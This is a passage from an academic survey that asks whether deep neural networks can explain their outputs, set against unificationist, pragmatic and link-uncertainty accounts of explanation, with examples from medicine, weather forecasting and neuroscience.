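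Erasmus and Brunet also appeal to Kitcher's remark that all explanation is, in a certain sense, deductive. But that remark doesn't imply that every deduction is an explanation. The word "acceptable" may have added to the confusion. Kitcher calls a derivation acceptable relative to a body of beliefs if it is valid and all its premises are among those beliefs. The derivation of a mammogram's grade passes that test, but so does the magical argument. Kitcher uses acceptability only to select candidates for the explanatory store.

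Kitcher relaxes the membership rule in places. A person can answer a question with a fragment of a derivation from the store. A new kind of derivation can explain something if scientists who came across it would rationally revise their beliefs and add its pattern to the store. He also recognises that people still explain trajectories with Newtonian mechanics, which no longer agrees with accepted physics. In a footnote, he is unsure whether our derivations would fail to explain if they all contained harmless idle clauses. None of these concessions lets in every derivation that unifies less well than its rivals.

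Critics object that such an account is winner-take-all. Even if two sets of derivations differ only slightly in unifying power, derivations found only in the less unifying set explain nothing. Most people would say that Newton explained the orbits of the planets and that Einstein explained them better, but this is hard to say from the standpoint of present-day physics if only the best set explains. The objection gives Erasmus and Brunet a reason to want a less strict unificationism, but they present it as if it were already Kitcher's.

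It also causes trouble for Prasetya. If explanation comes in degrees, as Prasetya says, then a derivation that unifies very little might still be a very poor explanation, which is close to what Erasmus and Brunet claim. If the strict rule applies instead, the network's derivation is excluded only if a better set of derivations omits it. The magical argument is excluded because chemistry yields the same conclusion and many others. The derivation of a mammogram's grade may have no such competitor. If nobody has a more economical way to derive the grades, omitting the network's calculation would leave them underived, and the store would yield fewer conclusions.

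In the other half of their reply, Erasmus and Brunet think that unificationism is a way of assessing theories rather than single derivations, and that research on neural networks already has a good deal of unity. Gradient descent, the usual training method, applies to many systems, as does the technique of training a decision tree to imitate a network. Engineers use the ResNet-18 design for many kinds of image.

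These examples do show one method with many uses, but a method for producing explanations differs from the explanations it produces. Engineers could apply the tree technique to a thousand networks and get a thousand large trees with nothing in common. Gradient descent helps explain how the breast-density network got its weights, but an explanation of why the network classified one image as "dense" still needs those weights.

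### Why some networks may be more unified than others

Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, thinks both sides are wrong to expect the same answer for every network. He compares two students preparing for an arithmetic test. One memorises thousands of sums, while the other learns to line up the digits and carry, and so has less to remember and can answer more questions. Networks can resemble either student. Freeborn calls a network's internal model *unified* if one simple structure governs the whole range of inputs, and *fragmented* if separate pieces each handle a small part of it.

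Prasetya and his opponents argued about our explanations of a network, whereas Freeborn asks how the network represents its task. The two questions are connected. If one simple procedure produces all the outputs, a description of that procedure is a short explanation of them. If the outputs come from thousands of unrelated pieces, there may be no explanation shorter than a list of the pieces.

According to Freeborn's *conditionality thesis*, we should normally expect fragmentation, and unity arises only when something counteracts it. The first of his three reasons is that patchwork solutions are plentiful. Networks whose units replace negative values with zero always compute functions made of flat pieces. The nine-parameter network's function has three. Freeborn shows a small network that learned the surface of a doughnut as many small flat facets. The facets fit the shape closely, but none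 of them represents its roundness. He also cites a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels. The networks memorised the labels perfectly, although there was no pattern to find.

Training also tends to produce a patchwork of local fits before it produces a general rule. It changes the weights in small steps, which can more easily improve the fit in one region at a time than produce a rule that covers many regions. For instance, an image classifier may come to rely on the background of a photograph because that is enough to label the training examples correctly.

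A patchwork solution is stable because, once a network gets every training example right, a simpler solution would not lower its training error. Freeborn therefore expects a unified solution only when some other pressure favours simplicity and the task has a simple regularity that the network can represent.

### A network that learned to add

His main evidence is a small transformer, a miniature version of the kind of network behind chatbots. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described the surprising way such networks learn, and in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one of them had learned. The task was modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113, so each number had 113 possible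 values and there were 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained the network on a random portion of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

As Freeborn describes it, the network at first merely memorised the training pairs, soon becoming almost perfect on them while doing no better than chance on the test pairs. Accuracy on the test pairs did not improve during a long period of further training, then rose sharply until it was also almost perfect. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement "grokking".

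To find out what had changed, the researchers examined the scores the network gave each possible answer. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Describing the scores of a network that had only memorised its examples would take many waves. After the change, a few frequencies accounted for nearly all of the pattern, and the researchers traced these to an algorithm that adds numbers by combining rotations.

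A clock face shows how this works. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 10 is a turn of 300 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full circle and 90 degrees more, and the hand points to 3. Dividing and taking the remainder happens automatically, because a full circle brings the hand back to where it started. In symbols, let *a* and *b* be the inputs, *c* a possible answer and *θ* the angle for one unit. The network computes the sines and cosines of *θa* and *θb* and combines them to give each answer a score of

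cos(*θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder.

With a modulus of 113, one step around the circle is only about 3.2 degrees, so an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, barely less than the correct answer's 1. Other frequencies help distinguish the two. If a second rotation turns forty times as far for each unit, the correct answer still scores 1, but an answer that is wrong by one scores about −0.61. The network adds up the scores from several rotations, and only the correct answer scores well on all of them.

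The network had the same number of parameters before and after it learned this rule, and deriving an output from them took just as many steps, but the description of what it was doing became shorter. One rule now covered all 12,769 pairs, where previously one would have had to list memorised pairs. We therefore cannot tell from the parameter count, or from perfect accuracy on the training examples, whether a network has a short explanation. The case is also a counterexample to the idea that neural networks never produce their outputs from a small set of principles. The rule still does badly on Prasetya's other test, because it explains nothing outside a single arithmetic task.

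Freeborn attributes the change mainly to *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameter values added during training. The penalty keeps pushing the network towards simpler solutions even when there are no errors left to correct. He cites Power and colleagues for the claim that without weight decay the network would go on memorising indefinitely. No finite experiment could establish that, since a network that hasn't changed by the end of a run might have changed later. His thesis requires only the weaker claim that weight decay makes the change more likely.

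One arithmetic task can prove that such a change is possible, but not that it is common. Freeborn compares the network to a laboratory organism, which biologists choose because it is easy to study, not because it is typical. Modular addition has an exact rule that mathematicians already knew, so the researchers had a good idea of what to look for, and they could check the network on every possible input. Nobody can check a classifier on every possible mammogram, and radiologists disagree so much about breast density that there may be no short rule for a network to learn.

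Freeborn's evidence about larger systems comes from a 2025 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules that each apply to certain ranges of numbers. He says his thesis predicts this, because arithmetic is a marginal part of what these models learn and nothing in their training favours a simple solution to it in particular. But the language models also differ from the small transformer in size, training data and how they represent numbers, and developers commonly use weight decay on them too. We can't tell from the comparison which of these differences matters. It also doesn't establish Freeborn's further claim that adding parameters will not overcome fragmentation by itself. To test that, researchers would have to train networks of different sizes on the same task, with everything else the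 same.

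## The view that an explanation must be usable by a person

*Pragmatic* accounts of explanation start from the situation in which one person explains something to another. Their defenders hold that we can't say whether an explanation succeeds without asking who wants it and what for. Hempel's and Kitcher's accounts don't depend on who receives the explanation. Hempel checks whether a conclusion follows from laws, and Kitcher compares sets of derivations.

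Bas van Fraassen set out an influential version of this view in 1980. It starts from the claim that "An explanation is an answer to a why-question" (quoted in Hubert 2021, *Understanding Physics*). People can use the same words to ask different questions. A doctor who asks why the network graded a mammogram as "dense" may want to know why the grade wasn't "heterogeneous", the neighbouring category, or why the network graded this mammogram as dense and not the one the same patient had last year. The context determines which alternative the doctor means and what information is relevant. A derivation from 11 million weights shows that "dense" got the highest score, but it doesn't identify which difference between the two mammograms mattered.

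Van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a question, but he does not consider the abilities of the person asking, so a relevant answer could still be very long. Peter Achinstein's 1983 account, by contrast, starts with the act of explaining, in which a speaker intends to make something understandable to an audience. A speaker could hardly intend to make something understandable to a doctor by reading out 11 million numbers.

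The best argument for including the audience in a definition of explanation is that people want explanations for a purpose, such as catching errors or contesting a decision. If a definition ignores that purpose, a text can satisfy it without helping anyone. De Regt, in *Kelvin's dictum revived*, complains that the new mechanists define an explanation as a description of a mechanism without saying why such a description gives understanding. Even Craver, whose ontic conception has no role for readers, wrote in 2006 that complete descriptions of mechanisms would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings".

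### Seeing consequences without calculating

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposed *intelligibility* as a criterion for when a person can use a theory, and de Regt developed it in his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline, without exact calculation.

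Their example is the kinetic theory of gases. If someone heats a gas in a sealed container, the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. If someone squeezes the gas into half the space, the molecules hit the walls more often, and the pressure also rises. A physicist can see this without solving an equation. An exact calculation adds the amounts. For instance, heating the gas from 27 to 57 degrees Celsius raises its pressure by about 10 per cent.

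*Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) raises the objection that somebody must have done exact calculations at some point, or must at least know how the temperature of a gas relates to the energy of its molecules. That is probably true, but it doesn't count against the criterion, which is about what physicists can do once they have learned the theory.

The nine-parameter network passes a similar test. Suppose an engineer changes the output unit's weight of −2 to −1. Someone who understands the network can see that the second hidden unit now cancels any further growth in the first, so the output rises to 1 and stays there. The network now computes "or", which gives 1 when either input or both are 1, instead of "exclusive or". Nobody could look at a single weight in the breast-density network and predict the effect of such a change.

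By de Regt's definition, we understand a phenomenon scientifically if and only if we have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and doesn't contradict itself. This seems to allow explanations that rest on unintelligible theories and give no understanding, as Erasmus and colleagues would expect. But de Regt also argues that scientists can't produce correct explanations without intelligible theories. The review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes him for sometimes treating his definition of understanding as a test of whether something is an explanation at all.

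### More components, less explanation

Ratti and López-Rubio (2018), in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, apply de Regt's idea to molecular biology and draw a conclusion about explanation itself. One of their examples is how some bacteria defend themselves against viruses. Such a bacterium makes one enzyme that destroys viral DNA by cutting it at certain sequences, and another that protects the bacterium's own DNA by chemically marking the same sequences. A biologist who knows this can see at once that a bacterium without the marking enzyme would destroy its own DNA.

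The biologist can also check this in a laboratory. Craver and Darden call such a check a "build-it test", because it treats a model as a recipe for producing or changing a phenomenon. Biologists often start with a "how-possibly" model, a guess about which parts are involved, and use these tests to turn it into an explanation. For Ratti and López-Rubio, a model is intelligible if biologists can use it to design such tests, or if it is an outline that they can fill in with particular genes and molecules. Their argument then runs as follows:

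1. A how-possibly model can become an explanation only if it is intelligible to the people working with it.
2. Models with a great many components are not intelligible.
3. Machine learning performs better with more components, and so leads to models with a great many.
4. Therefore such models cannot become explanations.

For step 2, Ratti and López-Rubio rely on Mary Hegarty's research into how people reason about diagrams of mechanical systems. People work out the motion of one part at a time. They have to remember the results for earlier parts, and those memories fade as they work through more parts. Notes and computer simulations help, but Ratti and López-Rubio doubt that these help enough with very large systems.

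For step 3, Ratti and López-Rubio describe PARADIGM, an algorithm published in 2010 that estimates which molecular pathways have gone wrong in a cancer patient. It represents each pathway as a set of linked nodes, which stand for genes and other molecules. Each node is activated, normal or deactivated, and the algorithm estimates unmeasured states from the states of linked nodes. Scientists decide how many nodes to include. Ratti and López-Rubio write that a larger model "might yield better predictions", and in the next sentence they write that it will. The weaker claim is more plausible, because extra nodes could also add errors.

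PARADIGM is also a poor test of whether size prevents explanation. Its links record whether one molecule promotes or inhibits another, but not how. A version with three nodes would also omit how, and a new mechanist would reject it for that reason. Moreover, the explanandum here is a tumour's behaviour. Even if PARADIGM's models can't explain that, someone might still be able to explain why the algorithm produced a particular estimate.

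The argument depends on its first premise. Erasmus and colleagues could accept everything else, since they agree that complexity makes explanations harder to understand. Ratti and López-Rubio support the premise by pointing out that biologists develop explanations through tests, and that they can't plan tests with a model they can't use. But this concerns how people find explanations. It may show that biologists will never work out a very complicated mechanism, without showing that a full and correct description of it would fail to explain anything. Engineers don't have to discover the parts of a neural network by experiment, because they have the list of weights and a computer can do the derivation.

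Phyllis Illari holds that scientists understand a phenomenon mechanistically when they have a mechanistic explanation they can use. Hubert agrees that such explanations are useful, but thinks their usefulness is a by-product. On his view, they give understanding because they describe what a system consists of and how its parts produce the phenomenon.

Ratti and López-Rubio also describe intelligibility in two ways, and a neural network can meet one description without meeting the other. They first call it the ability to intervene successfully on the basis of a model, and later the ability to anticipate how changing one step would affect the others. An engineer can change any weight in ResNet-18, run the network again and get the exact result, so the network does very well on the first description. It fails on the second, which is the one the argument needs, because the engineer relies on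 the computer to calculate the effect instead of anticipating it.

It is also unclear whether the argument sets a limit on size or describes a gradual loss of explanatory power. Ratti and López-Rubio write that being able to use a model is "not a yes/no thing", and that a model becomes less explanatory as its components increase. Yet they conclude that very complex models cannot become explanations at all. That conclusion requires a cut-off, but they leave the limits of human reasoning to experiments and say only that nobody could reconstruct a mechanism from a list of hundreds of entities. Their premises therefore support at most a gradual loss.

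Even the gradual version needs qualifying, because the number of components matters less than how many different interactions a person has to keep track of. In a row of a thousand dominoes, anyone can see what will happen if someone removes the five-hundredth, because each domino acts on the next in the same way.

The same two philosophers made a stronger claim in 2021. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* quotes them as saying that molecular biologists who want the best performance from machine learning "cannot even in principle" produce full mechanistic explanations. Research on human memory can't support the words "in principle", because a different reader, or the same reader with better tools, might do better.

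### Understanding as successful use

Páez defends usability without claiming that it defines explanation. He denies that anyone has a scientific explanation of a deep network's outputs, partly because he doubts that weights can serve as laws. He also does not adopt a pragmatic theory of explanation, because he thinks such theories tend to describe how people use the word "explanation" without saying when they ought to use it. He would rather ask whether people understand the system, and he thinks it hardly matters whether we call the methods that help them "explanations".

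He uses an example from de Regt to show what understanding adds to knowledge. A student who says that global warming happens "because of the increase of CO2 in the atmosphere" has named the cause correctly, but may not know how carbon dioxide causes warming. To understand global warming, she must grasp how the cause produces the effect, and for that she needs a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

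Many philosophers use the word "grasp" here, which can sound like a private mental event that nobody else could check. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski instead treat understanding as an ability. On their view, people understand something if they can say how it would have turned out in other circumstances, what effect a given change would have, and how to get a result they want. Ylikoski adds in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* that when we can't intervene in something, we may be able to show that we understand it by predicting how it will behave.

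An examiner can test such abilities without relying on a person's feeling of having understood, which is unreliable. J. D. Trout has argued that scientists throughout history have felt they understood things when their explanations were wrong.

For neural networks, Páez recommends *surrogate models*, simple imitations such as a decision tree trained to copy the network. A user can follow a branch that the actual case did not take and see what the result would have been. The tree doesn't match the network exactly, but Páez requires only that it be, in Catherine Elgin's phrase, "true enough" for the user's purposes. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and the right size for a surrogate depends on the user. A scientist may need a detailed map of causes, while someone else may need a small tree with very few variables.

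One of his examples is a method that Benjamin Letham and colleagues published in 2015, which produces short lists of if-then rules. They tested it on estimating the risk of stroke. The lists are about as complicated as the scoring systems doctors already use and performed about as well as some more complex methods trained on the same data. The difficulty is that the method draws its rules from the data and doesn't imitate another model. A doctor who uses a list well therefore understands the list, and perhaps something about strokes, but not any neural network.

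Even with a real surrogate, someone who uses the tree skillfully may not understand the network. Wherever the two disagree, the doctor will correctly say what the tree would do but be wrong about the network. Páez's own standard suggests addressing this by asking users to predict the network's outputs in new cases, as some experimenters have done.

His idea of successful use is also rather broad, since he counts fixing a system, profiting from it and gaming it as possible signs of understanding. A radiologist could profit from the breast-density network just by trusting its grades, without knowing what would have changed them. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard is better here because it requires correct answers to what-if questions.

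### Three replies to the pragmatists

Erasmus and colleagues expect pragmatists to object that their derivations do not guarantee understanding, and they give three reasons for keeping their own view.

Traditional philosophers point out that their view already allows for different contexts, since someone explaining a network can choose whichever of the four accounts suits the purpose without making the audience part of the definition of explanation. This answers the charge that they force a single account on every situation, but it doesn't help a doctor who can't use any of the results. The deduction and the unit-by-unit mechanism both run to millions of statements, and the inductive-statistical account doesn't address the grade.

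They next reply that pragmatists accept the usual structure of explanans, explanandum and a process connecting them, and merely add to it. Pragmatists could therefore adopt the theory of interpretation too, although their version would be more complicated. This seems right, but it doesn't show that pragmatists are wrong. For them, an unreadable derivation isn't yet an explanation, so interpreting it would create an explanation rather than convert one into another. The engineer would do the same work either way. A simpler theory is preferable only if the part it leaves out is unnecessary, and pragmatists hold that the audience is necessary.

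The reply that Erasmus and colleagues consider most important is that separating explanation from understanding shows which of the two complexity damages. The distinction is useful in practice. A hospital without its classifier's weights needs to get them from the manufacturer, whereas a hospital that has the weights but can't make sense of them needs an interpretation. Saying only that both hospitals "lack an explanation" would miss this difference.

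This is the best of the three replies, but it shows only that we need two words to mark the difference. Pragmatists can do that by saying that the second hospital has a complete derivation but no explanation. To decide between these ways of speaking, we have to see which has more awkward consequences.

### One text, different readers

One awkward consequence for pragmatists is that the same set of statements may explain something to one reader but not to another, because only one of them has the training to use it. The statements are equally true for both readers, and the conclusion follows from them equally well.

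What readers find intelligible can also change. In the 1920s, physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics, and Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics was much harder to picture than Erwin Schrödinger's wave theory. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) retells de Regt's account of the debate, in which Schrödinger held that only theories we can visualise in space and time are intelligible. Wolfgang Pauli thought that physicists would find matrix mechanics intelligible once they were familiar with it. Heisenberg came to agree, and in 1927 he wrote that we understand a theory when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in simple cases and have checked that applying it never leads to contradictions.

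Notation also affects whether a person can use an explanation. Anyone who uses ordinary numerals can multiply 47 by ten at sight, but doing the same multiplication in Roman numerals, from XLVII to CDLXX, takes some work. De Regt allows for this by requiring only that a theory be intelligible in at least one of its representations.

De Regt accepts that intelligibility varies but denies that this makes it a matter of taste. *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (2018) says that it depends on whether scientists' skills suit the qualities of the theory. Some scientists reason well with pictures and others with equations, so they may find different theories intelligible. But other people can test whether a given group can foresee a theory's consequences. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) therefore describes de Regt's criterion as an objective test. Similarly, whether someone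 can read a Finnish text depends on which languages they know, but it isn't a matter of opinion.

This is a good answer if the subject is understanding. But if intelligibility also decides what counts as an explanation, matrix mechanics explained the behaviour of atoms only once physicists got used to it, although neither the theory nor the atoms had changed. De Regt accepts a similar result elsewhere when, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he allows that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it.

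A pragmatist can make this less strange by always saying for whom something is an explanation. But then the claim that 11 million weights don't explain a mammogram's grade is incomplete, because it may be true for a doctor today and false for a later reader with different training or a better notation. No number of statements would then be too many for every reader.

Another difficulty is whether to count what a person can do only with tools. With a computer and the full list of weights, a person can find out what the breast-density network would do with any altered mammogram. If that counts as the person's own ability, the full list passes Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test. If no tools are allowed, the test implies that many people don't understand long division, because they can't do it without paper.

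By de Regt's criterion, a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Running the network is an exact calculation, however little time it takes, so it doesn't meet the criterion. But de Regt offers this only as a sufficient condition, and leaves open that theories might be intelligible in other ways. To use the criterion to show that the list of weights is unintelligible, someone would have to argue that there are no other ways, at least for neural networks.

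## The view that missing evidence, not size, limits what a model can explain

So far, what we have been explaining has nearly always been something a network does, such as grading a mammogram as "dense". But scientists often train a network on records of the weather, the brain or a disease because they hope to learn why these things behave as they do. A derivation from the weights explains why the network forecast a storm, but it doesn't by itself explain the storm, because the weights are facts about a program and not causes of the storm.

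Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that how well a model helps us understand the world is limited mainly by *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain, rather than by the model's complexity or opacity. Many philosophers of science would expect less help from a large network. They think we learn most from simple models that leave out nearly everything, because such models are easy to work with and draw attention to the factors that matter.

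### Coins on a checkerboard

Her example of a simple model is Thomas Schelling's account of how neighbourhoods become segregated. The squares of a checkerboard stand for houses, and two kinds of coin stand for residents of two races. A coin stays if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. This is a mild preference, since a coin with eight neighbours will stay even if five are of the other kind. Yet by the time the coins stop moving, the board is segregated.

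Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without racist institutions. This makes it a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation would tell us why real cities are segregated, and studying the model more closely cannot provide one. When Schelling introduced it, there was no evidence that such preferences caused people to move. W. A. V. Clark tested the idea in the early 1990s and found some limited support. If researchers had instead found that institutions caused all real segregation, the model would have explained none of it, even though it would have been just as simple.

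Sullivan also uses Schelling's model to show how much we can ignore. We don't need to know whether Schelling used coins or a computer, or the order in which particular coins moved. Similarly, a climate scientist whose model multiplies all the whole numbers from 1 to 7 doesn't need to know which method the computer uses. Sullivan calls these hidden details *implementation black boxes*.

She grants that Schelling's model would explain hardly anything if all we knew about it was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. She argues that we know more than that about deep networks. Engineers know how they trained and tested a network. They can also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output, to detect when a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

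### Three networks that are equally hard to read

Sullivan then compares networks she considers equally opaque. In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues published a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs, and claimed that it did so better than dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to whether it is cancerous, and appearance is the main reason they investigate one. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help people understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. She adds that this holds only for some patients, because the developers trained the network mainly on white skin.

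The poorly supported network comes from a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who trained it to predict sexual orientation from dating-website pictures of white Americans. Given five pictures each of two people, one of whom was gay, it correctly identified the gay person 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But they acknowledged that the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Other research also counts against the theory. The network doesn't explain why people have the sexual orientation they do, however accurate it is.

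A third network, "deep patient", falls between the two. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained it on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested its predictions for 78 medical conditions. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is a poor predictor of who will develop the disease. The network may partly track doctors' decisions to order tests instead of the causes of illness.

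If the three networks are equally opaque but give us different amounts of understanding, then opacity can't account for the difference. But opacity could still reduce the understanding we get from all three. If three plants get the same amount of water but different amounts of light, and they grow differently, we learn that light matters but not whether water does. To find out whether opacity matters, we would have to compare an opaque model with a transparent one that has equally good evidence behind it.

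The skin-cancer network suggests that the transparent model would have an advantage. Sullivan points out that such a network can discover new visual signs of disease for researchers to investigate. But researchers must first find out what those signs are, and the network only classifies each picture. With Schelling's model, everyone knew which assumption needed testing.

### Two kinds of understanding

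Räz and Beisbart replied to Sullivan in 2022 that her claim holds for a weak notion of understanding but fails for a strong one. The weak notion is *objectual* understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected. A doctor gains some of it by learning from deep patient that certain entries in a medical record often precede schizophrenia. The strong notion is *explanatory* understanding, a grasp of why something is so. It requires something close to the actual explanation, and the doctor still can't say why any particular patient developed schizophrenia.

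They also doubt that deep patient gives a how-possibly explanation of disease. Sullivan says it explains how one model can predict many diseases, but that is a fact about prediction. Unlike Schelling's coins, which give a possible cause of segregation, deep patient's success gives no possible cause of schizophrenia.

A network also differs from a program that multiplies the numbers from 1 to 7. We can state in one line what that program computes, even if we don't know its method, but nobody can do this for a network that reads handwritten digits. Even if the pictures are only 28 pixels wide and 28 high, and every pixel is black or white, the number of possible pictures is 237 digits long. A standard collection used for training and testing contains 70,000 labelled examples, so people know the right answer for only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

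Räz and Beisbart's main objection is that a model can make accurate predictions for the wrong reasons. One example is the pneumonia model that Lipton mentions. Someone who used it to understand the disease would conclude that asthma protects patients. Sullivan could call this link uncertainty, since the problem is a mismatch between the model and the disease. But to discover the mismatch, someone has to know both how the model uses asthma and how hospitals treat patients who have it. Räz and Beisbart conclude that we can't cleanly separate understanding a model from having evidence that connects it to the world. This seems right when researchers have to look inside a model to find out what evidence they need.

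### What it takes to understand a forecast

In 2025, Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asked what more a scientist would need if she had trained a network, used it to make a prediction and wanted to understand why the predicted event occurs. He drew five conditions from existing accounts of understanding and deliberately left them open to different interpretations:

1. There must be an explanation, that is, an argument that leads to the event, contains no irrelevant information, and includes something like a law, a cause, a mechanism or a unifying pattern.
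2. The explanation must be true, or at least fit the main observations.
3. The scientist must accept it.
4. She must be able to reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different.
5. She must have a good reason for accepting it.

His main example is weather forecasting. In 2021, Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained networks to forecast four variables worldwide, including the temperature two metres above the ground. They used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather, yet the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. We can write each forecast as an argument. The first premise is that the variables had certain values at a certain time. The second is that later values depend on earlier ones in the way the network's function specifies. The conclusion is that the variables will have particular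 values later. The second premise may be true, but it isn't a known law, and it doesn't mention a cause or a mechanism.

A conventional forecasting program contains the Navier–Stokes equations, which follow from laws of nature and describe how fluids move. No one could follow all its calculations by hand, any more than a network's, but we know that it applies those laws because programmers put them there. So it is doubtful that a network meets the first condition because scientists lack a description of what it does in terms of air, heat and pressure, not because it does so much calculation.

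Beisbart uses the same point against Sullivan. We may have excellent evidence that a network correctly tracks how today's weather correlates with tomorrow's, and so have little link uncertainty of that kind, but still not know whether the network contains an explanation of tomorrow's weather. If it contains a possible explanation, link uncertainty may cover the question of whether that explanation is the actual one, though he finds Sullivan's definition unclear on this.

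Some networks do contain explanations. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained one on the observed orbits of bodies in the solar system, then searched for a formula that matched its internal values and found Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". By contrast, The Transmitter's essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer trained on simulated orbits that could predict how planets move but did not find the underlying laws.

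A scientist might have good reason to believe that a network contains the correct explanation without knowing what it is. Beisbart compares this to trusting that a friend knows where a party is. The scientist's belief partly meets the third and fifth conditions, but it gives the scientist no explanation to reason with.

A researcher can learn more by running a model several times with different inputs. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger did this in 2020 with a model made of many decision trees, which had learned from monthly global temperatures and data on influences that warm or cool the planet. The model reproduced the observed warming only when human influences were included. If the model is accurate, human activity is at least part of the cause of the warming, and researchers can conclude this without examining the individual trees.

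This supports Sullivan better than her own medical examples do, because the conclusion depends on evidence about the climate, not on the model's inner workings. But the comparison identifies a cause only if no other cause changes along with the one the researchers remove, and to be sure of that, they must already know a good deal about the climate. It also doesn't show how human activity warms the planet, which climate scientists know from other work.

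### Predicting the brain and understanding it

Neuroscientists face a similar choice between models. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that the models that predict neural activity most accurately give researchers less understanding of the brain. Her claim covers only models meant to represent what groups of neurons compute.

One of her cases concerns devices that read signals from the motor cortex, a part of the brain involved in movement, and use them to control a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, researchers decoded these signals with a method that Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published in 1986. It assumes that each neuron fires fastest when the intended movement is in its preferred direction. The predicted movement is the sum of a set of arrows, one for each neuron, that point in the neurons'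 preferred directions and are longer for neurons that fire faster. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires three times as fast as one that prefers "left", the predicted movement is about 18 degrees left of straight down.

The method also assumes that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread and that firing falls off along a particular curve, and both assumptions are false. But anyone who knows the method can see without calculating that more firing from the "left" neuron will turn the movement further left. This meets de Regt's criterion of intelligibility, which Chirimuuta relies on.

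In 2012, David Sussillo and colleagues used a recurrent network, which takes its own earlier outputs as input, to learn the relation between neural firing and movement directly from recordings. Users reached targets faster with it than with an established method that assumed a simple proportional relation. But the researchers could no longer say, even roughly, how a change in firing would alter the movement.

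Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in research on vision. Early models of neurons in the eye and the visual cortex added up the light that fell on different parts of a small region of the visual field. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well, but not responses to photographs. Networks trained on recordings of these neurons do much better with natural scenes, but they don't give researchers a formula for what the neurons compute. She thinks that because the neurons' computations are complicated, a model that closely approximates them will be complicated too, and that the older models were intelligible only because they were inaccurate.

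Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that simple models are easier to understand, but deny that they therefore give us a better understanding of the brain. They argue that how easily we understand a model differs from how much we can learn from it. In their example, Alice and Bob want to predict a quantity that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two numbers, which he does perfectly, but his predictions are poor. Alice's model has five terms. She forgets one and sometimes muddles the others, but still predicts better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the phenomenon better, although Bob understands his model better than she understands hers.

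The example doesn't settle the dispute, because it uses accurate prediction as the measure of understanding, and Chirimuuta argues that a model can predict accurately without providing understanding. Alice also knows her formula and can work through most of it in her head, which nobody can do with the recurrent network. Crook and Kästner list other signs of understanding a phenomenon, such as being able to answer many questions about it and control it, but the example doesn't test these.

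A study of working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a short time, supports this view better. One hypothesis is that brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons contribute to working memory. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to remember items over a delay, some with a mechanism for such changes and some without. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with the mechanism performed better after losing connections, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex in primates. This is evidence for the hypothesis, and it doesn't depend on anyone being able to interpret the networks' weights.

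How much of a model has to be intelligible depends on the question. Crook and Kästner note that researchers choose a network's layout, learning rule and training goal, so these parts are not opaque. Understanding them is enough to investigate whether a certain mechanism improves memory, but Chirimuuta's question of what a group of neurons computes also requires understanding the function the network has learned.

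Even a highly accurate network may not work like the brain. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that object-recognition networks are poor models of human vision, partly because they rely more on texture whereas people rely more on shape. Crook and Kästner respond that researchers can provisionally accept the network features that have independent evidence, such as individual units that specialise in ways similar to real neurons, and reject others. Researchers can then vary the networks' design and training and compare the results with brain recordings. This is a practical way to reduce what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, although it involves looking closely inside the networks.

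### What the position concedes about size

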